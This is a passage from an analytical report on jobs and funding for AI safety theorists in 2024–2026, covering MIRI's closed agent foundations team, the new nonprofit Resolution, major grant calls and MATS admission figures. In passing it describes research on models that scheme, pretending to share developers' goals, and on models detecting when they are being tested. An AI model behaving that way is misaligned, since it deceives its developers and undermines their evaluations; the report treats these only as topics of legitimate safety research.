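The researchers left at the end of June. According to that month's newsletter (MIRI, 2024), Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team but had grown increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group whose money MIRI would administer, but decided against both. A MIRI employee added in the comments that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee personally thought it good that such research existed.

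In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, and wanted to hire more people for its communications and technical governance teams in 2025. About half of the narrow posts in McAleese's list therefore disappeared because an employer that could afford them stopped believing in the research. More money for MIRI would not have saved those posts, so a lack of funding does not explain this part of the shortage. The timing also fits the MATS claim fairly closely, since the team left about five weeks after MATS published its report.

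Losing their posts did not immediately drive the researchers out of the field. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote in August of being out of a job for a little over a month, and of applying for grants and looking for jobs without yet securing funding. One researcher's first weeks of unemployment are weak evidence about a market, but Demski was among the best-known people in agent foundations, and no employer was waiting to take over the team. A commenter on the newsletter had spent several weeks trying to arrange a legal and financial home for the team's members. The commenter thought the likely short-term solution was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers, because the team had not agreed on a leader or an agenda.

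### Posts of six months or more

A three-month fellowship such as Altair's, or PIBBSS's summer fellowship, can introduce someone to the field but is hard to live on. So the posts below all last at least six months or have no fixed end. They come from 2026 calls, and most belong to the wide count.

Principia, Andrew Saxe's group on the theory of deep learning, made the smallest of these calls, seeking two or three fellows for six months. It would consider twelve months for exceptional candidates who needed the extra time. It preferred but did not require a doctorate, and it could not sponsor visas.

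PrincInt (formerly PIBBSS) and the Fields Institute, a mathematical research institute in Toronto, jointly advertised two-year postdoctoral positions in the mathematics of interpretability. One approach is to analyze large neural networks with mean-field methods from physics, which replace the interactions among many parts with their average effect. The postdocs have mentors from both mathematics and AI safety.

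In the spring, Timaeus was looking for three research scientists, an engineer and possibly a research lead. Applicants did not need deep knowledge of singular learning theory, so a mathematician from another field could apply.

All of these are small beside Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of AISI, and Daniel Murfet, head of research at Timaeus, founded it with colleagues from both organisations. They aim to employ 40 to 80 FTEs within two years. Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, they want to have reasons to expect that it will be safe, and they plan to look for those reasons using both theory and experiment. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution invited theorists to apply for research scientist posts and promised pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer.

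Resolution's advertisement for *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists salaries from $236,000 to $930,000 and gave preference to applications received by 28 September 2026. Resolution wants philosophers to clarify what it would mean for a model to be honest or morally competent, which moral theories should guide models, and how much conceptual research people can safely delegate to models. Applicants need a doctorate in a relevant field or a record of rigorous research, and an interest in connecting philosophy with experiments. The posts belong in the middle count because the questions concern how developers train and shape today's kind of models, though some of the projects will be experimental.

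| Post | Number | Length | Pay | Background | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principia research fellow | 2–3 | 6 months, possible extension | $40,000–50,000 for six months | Theoretical machine learning, physics or applied mathematics | Wide |
| Fields Institute postdoc | At least 2 | 2 years | CAD 70,000–90,000 a year | Mathematics, at postdoctoral level | Wide |
| Timaeus research scientist | 3 | – | – | Deep knowledge of singular learning theory not required | Wide |
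| Resolution research scientist | – | – | Well above nonprofit norms | Experienced theorists and experimenters | Middle or wide, depending on the project |
| Resolution philosophy researcher | – | No fixed term | $236,000–930,000 a year | Doctorate or research record | Middle |

Principia's call offers about as many posts as the one from Toronto, but much less research time. Its two or three fellowships fund 1 to 1.5 years of research in total, while a single Fields postdoc funds two. Principia's salaries come to $80,000 to $100,000 a year, and even Resolution's lowest level pays 2.4 to 3 times as much.

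Only some of the 40 to 80 posts Resolution is aiming for would be new posts for theorists. Some of its staff will be engineers or operations people, and some of its theorists came from Timaeus, which the wide count already includes, or from AISI. If every post at Resolution went to a theorist and nothing else changed after 2025, replacing Timaeus's 8 FTEs with Resolution's 40 to 80 would raise the wide count from 24 to between 56 and 96. Those assumptions are very generous, so the true increase will be smaller, but Resolution could still change the wide count more than everything else in the table combined.

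None of the posts in the table is narrow. The one sizeable source of narrow posts in 2026 was also at Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen announced a group of five, made up of himself, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They intend to continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team, with projects on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Their five posts are equal to more than half of the 9 FTEs in McAleese's narrow rows, and well above the two a year that would keep the narrow share constant.

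For someone entering the market, the gain is smaller. The team already had its five members when Gillen announced it, so someone looking through job adverts would have seen no opening. At least two of the five had worked at MIRI, and one of them had been looking for a job two years earlier. Resolution has given secure employment to theorists who were already in the field and restored about half of what MIRI closed. Gillen says the team will soon recruit more experienced researchers and later hire interns and junior researchers, but gives no numbers.

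### What employers said in late 2025

Advertisements show what organisations decided to ask for, but not why. MATS Research looked into the reasons again in the last quarter of 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They came from laboratories, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks and government bodies, and talked mostly about technical work. As in 2024, the published result is a summary of impressions. For example, Teichman writes that most of the technical organisations expected a certain change, but not how many did.

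The main complaint was a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but each senior researcher can supervise only a few well, so even organisations with money for more staff often could not absorb them. Some larger organisations had room to grow, but internal rules on headcount stopped them.

Employers became extremely selective because they were short of supervisors. They preferred experienced researchers who could set an agenda, work alone and be useful immediately. They gave the most weight to having worked with the candidate, or to a strong reference from a colleague whose judgement they knew, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. They dismissed ordinary academic references because, in their view, professors call every student brilliant. Some thought three-month fellowships were too short to show whether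 someone could work independently or only did well under close supervision. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, which would produce little research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates.

These habits are probably especially hard on theorists. An experimenter can collect references at dozens of organisations, but only a handful of people in the narrow count could give a calibrated opinion of a proof about agency. This is an inference, because the interviews do not treat theorists as a separate group.

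Laboratories told Teichman that research and implementation had become distinct jobs. Researchers test new ideas about safety, while implementers build those ideas into products without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Laboratories filled the implementation jobs largely with their own engineers. Neither job, as described, leaves much room for a pure theorist, although a research team could in principle employ one.

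Demand across technical organisations was still strongest for Iterators, as in 2024, and demand for Amplifiers was growing, especially in governance. The new finding was that most of the technical organisations interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would take over more of the day-to-day running of experiments. Interviewees said experienced engineers already got far more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted bad code without noticing. Over two to five years, they expected to need fewer junior people for technical work and more people with research taste, meaning a sense of which problems are promising and how to narrow them to a feasible project.

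A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 findings had held up, since it would be bad to train people for Connector jobs that never appeared. MATS replied that nobody had formally checked. Its impression was that the three types remained sound but the emphasis was shifting, with laboratories starting to look for a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least for Iterators with extreme research taste. MATS suggested looking again in two years.

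The forecast could also come true without helping theorists. Organisations may value their existing Connectors more highly but create no new posts. Most Connectors, as MATS described them in 2024, run experiments.

### Whether 2026 hiring bears the forecast out

Resolution is the best evidence for the forecast, because its founders give nearly the same reason for hiring theorists. They write that coding agents have improved so rapidly since late 2025 that AI can now run experiments. They add that research needs people who can tell real progress from apparent progress. A proof, or even part of one, helps decide which of many automated projects deserve attention. The founders also think successful automation makes new ideas and research directions more valuable.

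Resolution has also made the Connector's role a job that people can be hired for. Its research directors will choose their own directions and staff, and its research areas will depend on which directors join. It invites people with a promising research area that it has missed to get in touch, so there is at least one exception to the rule that employers never advertise for Connectors. $52 million of its grant depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs, so it has another reason to fill posts.

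The other new posts support the forecast much less. Principia and Timaeus wanted people with theoretical ability, but the job was to develop an existing line of research, which is closer to an Iterator's work than a Connector's.

Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's main team on existential risk from AI concentrates more on getting its work into production than it did two years ago. They believe the field is now "fully in the midgame". They describe research priorities, not vacancies, so the team could still be hiring people with new ideas. But their account is some evidence that employers who expect very capable AI soon may turn to implementation instead of new foundations.

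Agent foundations fits the forecast only loosely, even at Resolution. Gillen writes that one reason for joining was to try using AI to speed up the team's research, but is unsure how much it will help. Gillen also thinks this research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, a view close to the one that led MIRI to let its team go. Resolution is willing to pay for agent foundations alongside faster projects, partly because its founders hope to apply some of the deeper ideas to language models. Resolution's policy of backing many approaches therefore explains the team's posts at least as much as any general rise in demand for Connectors does.

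The interviews did not address one problem with the forecast, which is that AI may take over routine proofs as well as routine experiments. Resolution's founders mention that AI had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and they plan to use models for mathematics as well as code. If models can prove most clearly stated theorems, a theorist whose main skill is proving them is in much the same position as an Iterator whose main skill is running experiments. The founders expect people to remain better, for now, at choosing which theorems to prove and which definitions to use. Demand would then rise for a few theorists with unusually good judgement and might fall for the rest.

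The forecast's two years run until late 2027, so it is too early to call it right or wrong. The support for it from 2026 comes mainly from one new organisation, Resolution, which began with a single funder. The year's other evidence is a few short fellowships, some postdocs and three scientific posts at Timaeus, all within established areas of research.

Even Resolution does not currently plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this may reduce opportunities for people early in their careers, since Resolution will compete with other new organisations for the same small group of senior researchers. They say they would welcome ideas for postdoc-like positions in which younger researchers could pursue their own agendas.

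## What funders ask for and what they pay for

Funders pay some researchers directly and support many of the nonprofits that employ theorists, so their preferences help determine which jobs exist.

### Four routes to a grant

A theorist can answer an open call, apply to a fund that supports individuals, join an employer that already has a grant, or reach a donor through a private recommendation.

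| Route | Who decides | What the theorist must specify in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | The funder's staff, sometimes with outside reviewers | A project on an announced topic, with a plan, a timetable and a budget |
| Fund for individuals | A few grantmakers, or one person with a budget to give away | A smaller project and its cost, often the applicant's own salary |
| Grant to an employer | The funder chooses the organisation, which chooses its staff | Whatever the employer asks of candidates |
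| Private recommendation | An adviser or grantmaker, then the donor | Little at first, because the grantmaker may make the first approach |

Open calls require the most detail. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, asked for a 300-word expression of interest and expected to reply within two weeks. If the staff were interested, applicants then sent a full proposal with research plans, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, the last step would probably be a short video call. The staff hoped to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal.

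The Alignment Project, UK AISI's fund for alignment research, also assessed applications in two stages. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff first judged every application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability. Shortlisted applicants then worked with AISI on their budget, their plan and their theory of change, which explains how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

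Funds for individuals are less formal. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest of funders. On Manifund, regrantors each decide independently how to spend a budget, and money can arrive within days. A theorist with an unusual agenda may find it easier to convince one regrantor than a committee, but Kosoy's request for a third researcher shows that funding on Manifund isn't guaranteed.

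A researcher who joins a funded employer does not need their own grant. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is the largest example, and it pays the salaries of the five members of the agent foundations team.

Private recommendation is the hardest funding route for researchers to pursue deliberately. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and directs most of its money through recommendations to them. Coefficient Giving accepts applications, but according to the bulletin, it usually finds grants through its own research. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a placement with the funder's technical team, mentions conversations in which staff pitch neglected work to potential grantees, but staff can only pitch to people they have heard of.

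### What the largest technical call asked of theorists

In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. In all of 2024, it had funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

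Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) describes 21 areas. Theorists could apply mainly under four of them. The staff starred eight favourites and marked three with a dagger to show they would have a high bar for them. They said their choice of favourites leaned towards areas their evaluators knew and was not meant to list the most important ones.

| Area | Mark | Count | What Open Philanthropy wanted to see |
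|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals | Star | Middle | Preferably, estimates that brute-force sampling can check |
| Theory of inductive biases | None | Middle or wide | Claims verified on real neural networks |
| The nature of agency, under "conceptual clarity" | Dagger | Narrow | A strong record in philosophically challenging domains |
| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Dagger | Depends on the proposal | A strong record, and a case that the central problems are tractable |

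Applicants in the starred area were to estimate the probability of rare outputs from the structure of a model's internal activity, which is close to the Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic explanations. Open Philanthropy called it one of its favourite topics for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. It preferred test cases where sampling was still feasible, so that researchers could check their estimates against the true frequency.

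Open Philanthropy wanted theories of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit its training data equally well. The theories were meant to explain why networks generalise and how likely training is to produce a model that schemes, which means pretending to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Open Philanthropy argued for paying theorists because some questions would require an exhaustive search over inputs or outputs, which no experiment can carry out. This problem will get worse as models improve, and people may also have reason to distrust what the models tell them.

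But Open Philanthropy thought it more sensible, wherever possible, to answer questions about today's language models with thorough experiments. Theory was eligible only if it did not rely heavily on unrealistic assumptions and the researchers verified that real networks did not commonly violate its claims. Open Philanthropy also encouraged them to test it on toy models and then on language models as early as possible. Kosoy and Pathak's theorem about robust bandits would have had difficulty meeting these conditions, because it is about an idealised learner and includes no claim about a trained network to check.

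Work like theirs fell in the category that Open Philanthropy marked with a dagger. Open Philanthropy wrote that it "may also be interested" in foundational research on agency, such as how to identify agents and which kinds of superintelligent mind stay stable when they reflect on themselves. It cited Benson-Tilsen, who had objected to MATS's footnote a year earlier, as one example. It preferred proposals with some connection to experiments and advised applicants to apply under a different area if they could.

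Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the high bar. It judged that the topic had exerted "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and it admitted it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. More applicants or more money would not change its judgment of the topic, but it could reduce any lack of expertise by hiring an evaluator or consulting the few people who know the subject. Both reasons would make a good proposal in agent foundations harder to fund than an equally good one on jailbreaks.

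This is the clearest written support for the funding half of the MATS claim, because it comes from the field's biggest funder and covers almost exactly what the narrow count covers. But it is evidence about a call, not about awards. Coefficient Giving financed Resolution in 2026, and Arb Research lists it among the funders of the learning-theoretic agenda. So the funder has paid for narrow theory, at least when the researchers were well known or the money went through an organisation.

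The moonshot area came closest to suiting someone without a developed research agenda, because Open Philanthropy expected to consider three- or six-month planning grants to develop a full proposal. But applicants needed a strong record in a difficult field where feedback is limited, which rules out most newcomers.

The call closed on 15 April 2025, with a grace period until 15 July. Since then Coefficient Giving has put more effort into looking for gaps itself. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026 with a notice that staff would spend more time finding and filling critical gaps. That notice covers only governance, but in 2026 Coefficient Giving also opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders who will build institutions around unsolved safety problems. It also has a rolling fund for individuals, described in Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds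 capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. The fund is not primarily for direct research, so a theorist could more easily use it to organise a workshop than to spend a year proving theorems.

### Government and joint calls

The Alignment Project was the large funding call most open to mathematicians. It opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million and took applications until 10 September, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. Later contributions raised the total to £27 million. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients could also get computing power and help from an AISI researcher.

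UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas that it thought the safety community underrated, an exception to the 2024 finding that funders preferred directions which already looked promising. In UK AISI's list of supporters, two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised its pursuit of provable guarantees. OpenAI, which contributed $7.5 million in February 2026, said it wanted to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods failed to scale, including "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*), which is nearly a definition of non-prosaic theory. But OpenAI also said its money would not influence the selection, so its statement is evidence of what the company hoped for, not of what the reviewers rewarded.

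The project's learning-theory agenda gave narrow theorists a limited opening. Besides the problem of a workable prior, which came from Kosoy's work, AISI asked for a formal model of agents that can run computations internally, with a procedure for learning the unknown program that governs them and a proven bound on their regret. It wanted these guarantees for agents that could run on the hardware of the largest AI systems, so that the proofs would apply to real systems as well as idealised reasoners. Most of the other questions are about training neural networks and belong in the middle or wide count.

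ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million, aims to let AI agents negotiate and cooperate securely on people's behalf. Its fundamental-research track covers formal AI security and open-ended "Bluesky" work, and ARIA wants to replace empirical assurances about coordinating agents with theoretical guarantees. Most of this work falls in the middle or wide count, though the Bluesky option leaves some room for a narrow proposal. ARIA takes applications on a rolling basis and reviews them quarterly, but it expects to fund only a small number and warns that it may make no awards in a given cycle.

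In the summer of 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation issued a funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and Google.org on the risks from interactions among many AI agents. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* cites work in game theory among its foundations, so a game theorist could plausibly apply. But the criteria include milestones that are ambitious, well defined and achievable within one or two years. Independent researchers may apply, but before the award becomes final they must find a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that receives and manages the money for them.

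Schmidt Sciences also ran a call on trustworthy AI. Its first aim, as summarised in Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, is to explain why frontier systems still learn the wrong goals despite companies' safety measures. A theorist could contribute to that, but the work would focus on AI systems built with current methods.

| Call | Deadline | Size of grant | Length of project |
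|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | 15 April 2025 | Typically $50,000–5 million | Usually 0.5–2 years for a single project |
| Alignment Project | 10 September 2025 | £50,000–1 million | – |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | 17 May 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and above | 1–3 years |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | 8 August 2026 | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–1 million | 1–2 years |
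| ARIA, Scaling Trust | Rolling, in quarterly batches | – | – |

The figures for Schmidt Sciences come from *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, a listing on an effective-altruism opportunities board. Any of these grants would pay for far more research than a three-month fellowship. But in the joint call, Schmidt Sciences said that it normally funds multi-year projects through one-year gifts, and that later gifts depend on progress. After twelve months, a theorist may have nothing to report except several definitions that didn't work, while an experimental team can usually show some data.

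### Where the awards went

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5 per cent of applications succeeded. Nearly all the rejections came at the first stage, where AISI shortlisted about one application in eight. It then funded 59 per cent of the shortlist. AISI's announcement does not break down the applications by subject, so it gives no success rate for theorists.

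AISI described three of the 60 projects to illustrate the range. In one, Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are applying the economics of rules, incentives and information to AI. They will model how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences, and ask what it should remember or forget. The project is theory aimed at controlling deployed systems, so it belongs in the middle count.

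Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli study a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a model will learn. They will also test the method at scale, so the project falls in the wide count.

The third project, LawZero's Scientist AI, is harder to classify. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible. They want to make a system that is safe by design, but much of the work is building it, so the project belongs in the wide count at most.

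A fourth award went to three principal investigators at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen. ELLIS Institute (2026) reports that the grant will pay five researchers to work full-time for two years on whether models can detect when someone is testing them. This work is experimental and falls outside all three counts.

| Awards described | Narrow | Middle | Wide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 0 | 1 | 2–3 | 4 |
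| Cooperative AI Foundation, list of July 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

As before, each count contains the one to its left. The four Alignment Project awards are not a random sample, and the announcements do not give their individual values, so the table does not show that a quarter of the money went to the middle count. AISI links to a full list of awardees, which would allow a proper classification. The list may well include at least one narrow award, since Arb Research name AISI as a funder of the learning-theoretic agenda. One narrow award among 60 would be 1.7 per cent of awards, about the same as the narrow share of posts in McAleese's headcount.

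The Cooperative AI Foundation publishes the value of each grant. The five recent awards it listed in July 2025 total about $570,000 after currency conversion. They cover how agents adapt to new teammates, how models acquire goals such as spite, how to measure an AI's ability to coerce, AI support for humanitarian negotiators, and the risks that interacting agents pose to international security. The project on coercion has a conceptual part, but its purpose is measurement. None of the five awards therefore went to theory. The foundation had made four more grants that year but had not yet published them, so anywhere from zero to four of the nine could be for theory.

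The Cooperative AI Foundation made an earlier grant of $500,000, for 2021 to 2025, to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon to develop decision theory and game theory for advanced machine agents. Judged by that description, the grant belongs in the narrow count, because the theory is about agents in general. It is nearly as large as the five recent grants together, so the size of the foundation's support for theory depends heavily on which years are counted. The grant also went to someone who was already a professor and could set up a laboratory.

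Many other calls do not include theory. The AI Safety Fund, for example, awarded more than $5 million to 11 recipients through calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation, and synthetic content, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A theorist might have contributed to one of those projects but could hardly have led one by doing theory.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn finances, made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025, by the bulletin's estimate. Tallinn's stated priorities include efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits and off-switches, and constructive ones such as safety specifications. He does not name theory as a priority, although SFF has supported Kosoy's agenda. The bulletin does not count applications, so it gives no success rate for SFF, and it does not divide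 the grants by research method.

### What has changed since the shortage of 2023

For several years before 2023, grantmakers mostly told John Wentworth that they lacked people and projects worth funding, not money. In July 2023, Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) that the situation had reversed within a month or two. The Lightspeed Grants programme had attracted far more promising applications than it could fund, and LTFF was also short of money. Wentworth was not a grantmaker and relied mostly on word of mouth, but an LTFF member confirmed in the comments that the fund could use more money.

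Commenters linked the change to the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Money connected to FTX had drawn many people and projects into the field, and the people remained after the money disappeared. Others doubted that money was the main constraint. One had heard from Open Philanthropy staff that they didn't have enough qualified grantmakers to distribute money quickly.

Another commenter reported that in 2022 Open Philanthropy had made 53 AI safety grants, with a median of $239,000, while LTFF had made 135, with a median of $19,000. If small grants take about as much work to check as large ones, a funder short of staff will prefer large grants, and an established organisation may get $1 million more easily than an individual gets $10,000. A reply suggested that what really mattered was whether the grantmakers knew the applicant. Under either explanation, an unknown theorist working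 alone is at a disadvantage.

The total has grown considerably since then. The bulletin's estimates, which it describes as rough and partly guesswork, show AI safety spending more than tripling in one year.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
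| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4 million |
| Total | $541 million | $1.78 billion |

Some money appears twice in these figures because funders also give to one another. They cover all of AI safety, so most of the total is unrelated to theory and much of it is not for research.

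The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the largest new donor. Its work on what it calls AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Theory could come under model safety, but the bulletin reports no particular interest in it and does not mark the foundation as open to applications. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is interested in cooperation between advanced AI systems, a more natural subject for game theorists, but the bulletin does not mark it as open either. Together the two expect to give $350 million, about a fifth of the total, and a theorist has no obvious way to apply for it.

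Meanwhile LTFF, the old fund for individuals, has shrunk. It spent about $5 million on AI safety in 2022, and the bulletin's current figure is about $3 million, which is a guess because the fund has not published a payout report for a long time. LTFF is also in a transitional period, and payments may be late. Open Philanthropy spent roughly 14 times as much as LTFF in 2022, and Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 is more than 100 times LTFF's current figure.

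New sources partly make up for this. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000, and BlueDot Impact began offering fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. Lightcone Commons, also started in 2026, plans four rounds a year, with an application that takes less time than SFF's. LTFF, Manifund and BlueDot together expect to spend about $13 million a year, which is well above LTFF's 2022 budget but under 1 per cent of the field's expected total.

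Coefficient Giving now describes the shortage much as grantmakers did before 2023. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that it and other funders do not receive promising applications for most of the activities they want. Examples include policy work in neglected countries, better specifications of how models should behave, and security software. In 2024, however, funders told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants. Both accounts can be true if many able people apply but few propose to build the particular things funders want. An able theorist, for example, would fill none of those gaps.

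The new money may also be unstable. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. The OpenAI Foundation and the companies' employees are certainly heavily exposed to AI, and Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that donors such as Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, are too. One person who commented on the draft reported a chatbot's estimate of 10 per cent and would have guessed higher. Such a fall would be a greater risk to research that takes many years to produce results than to a six-month experiment.

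### Is funding for theorists "vast"?

In late 2025 PIBBSS and its partner Iliad advertised six weeks of mathematical alignment research in London. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* describes the funding ecosystem for technical academics who move into alignment as "vast", and lists Open Philanthropy, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and AISI as places to apply. The organisers aimed to secure a further six to 24 months of independent funding for residents' projects. The funders MATS interviewed in 2024 had shown little interest in speculative new agendas.

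PIBBSS was recruiting, so it had a reason to sound encouraging. It was also writing mainly about people with doctorates or postdoctoral experience in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, who would leave the residency with a finished proposal. Benson-Tilsen had asked about a clever newcomer who wants three years to think about alignment from scratch. These applicants differ in experience and may also differ in what they want to study, so it helps to consider experience and topic separately.

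| | Established academic with a proposal | Newcomer with an open-ended plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics of today's networks | Eligible for most of the large calls | Mainly small grants; lacks the team or record that large calls look for |
| Agency and other narrow topics | Open Philanthropy's high-bar areas, some AISI questions, SFF | Mainly LTFF, Manifund and similar funds |

The top left cell fits PIBBSS's description. An academic there could have applied to calls worth tens of millions of pounds and dollars, and Open Philanthropy offered start-up money for new professors' laboratories. But "vast" describes only the amount of money, since several hundred institutions applied to the Alignment Project and more than nine in ten applicants received nothing.

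The bottom right cell fits the 2024 interviews. The newcomer has no track record and cannot honestly promise milestones for the second year. Reviewers who score feasibility will give such a plan a lower score even if they like the person. So both statements can be true, and experience explains part of the difference.

The research topic also matters. An established mathematician who switched from the geometry of neural networks to theories of agency would have the same credentials but move from an ordinary area of Open Philanthropy's call to one with a higher bar. PIBBSS's list of 35 possible projects is broader than most funders' lists. It includes decision theory, selection theorems and self-modifying agents, but none of these three is among the 20 projects that the organisers marked as more developed.

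Timing also favours people who already have a salary. The residency ended on 13 February 2026. The Alignment Project's first round had closed the previous September. AISI had announced that another would open in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now states that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. A resident could still apply to Schmidt Sciences by 17 May or to SFF between April and July. But SFF planned to announce its recommendations between September and November, and decisions on the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call were due in the autumn. An academic on leave can wait seven months for an answer, but a newcomer would need a small fast grant, savings or another job.

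Abram Demski, who looked for grants after leaving MIRI, is neither a newcomer nor a professor and so fits neither column. The funder that marked agency with a dagger in 2025 now pays for Demski's position at Resolution.

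## Candidates, training and mentors

Demski also mentors newcomers in MATS's theory track. The number of newcomers partly determines how thin the market is for them.

### How many people want to do theory

The best public count of theory candidates comes from MATS's summer 2026 round. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 687 of the 2,203 applicants ticked theory, though applicants could tick as many research tracks as they liked. MATS screened everyone centrally, then sent those who passed to "streams", each with one or more mentors and a shared research agenda.

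| Stage | Ticked theory | Ticked empirical | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screen | 600 | 1,592 | 1,991 |
| Reached the mentors' review | 229 | 638 | 804 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 75 | 147 | 189 |
| Received an offer | 36 | 107 | 126 |

Of the 687 applicants who ticked theory, 36 (about 5.2 per cent) got an offer, against 6.4 per cent of those who ticked the empirical track. Only 520 applicants did not tick empirical, so at least 167 of the 687 ticked both. Only 19 of the 126 people with offers had not ticked empirical, so at least 17 of the 36 had ticked both. Some of them probably joined empirical streams, so the number of theory places was probably below 36.

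Even if all 36 places were for theory, how scarce they were depends heavily on who counts as seeking one. There was one place for every 19 people who ticked the box, one for every six who reached the mentors' review, and one for every two whom a stream ranked.

The last ratio is the right one only if the filters removed nobody who could have done the work. MATS (2026) compared applications from three earlier cohorts with mentors' later ratings of the fellows, and found that the applications explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Mentors rate only people who got in, which makes the applications look less informative than they are. Still, the 612 people whom no stream ranked probably include some capable theorists.

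In 2024, yams and colleagues suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced Connectors. In the 2026 figures, two-thirds of the people who ticked theory dropped out before the mentors' review, but so did 62 per cent of those who ticked empirical, so weak applications do not seem unique to theory.

All these figures are closest to the wide count. For the narrow count, the closest thing to a count of interested people is attendance at agent foundations meetings. Iliad's *Announcing* invited applications for the third conference in a series, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with about 35 attendees. Topics included decision theory, logical induction and bounded optimality (how well an agent can do with limited computing power). A local student who asked about attending was encouraged to apply but warned that space was limited.

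The organisers chose the number 35, so it does not measure demand, and many of those attending presumably had posts already. The number is close to the 28 people Arb Research name in the narrow agendas. A reasonable guess is that several hundred people a year say they are interested in some kind of safety theory, several dozen can persuade a mentor to rank them, and fewer still are looking specifically for narrow work.

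### Short programmes and doctorates

MATS has dropped "Theory" from its full name, now Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, but still has a theory track. It describes the track's methods as largely "paper, pen, and proof" and looks for people who can work on problems that do not yet have the right formal definitions. In 2026, only Demski's stream, on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, clearly belonged in the narrow count. The Alignment Research Center's stream belonged in the middle count, and streams on singular learning theory and provable defences belonged in the wide one. Others, on interpretability methods, collective intelligence and the moral status of AI, fell largely outside all three.

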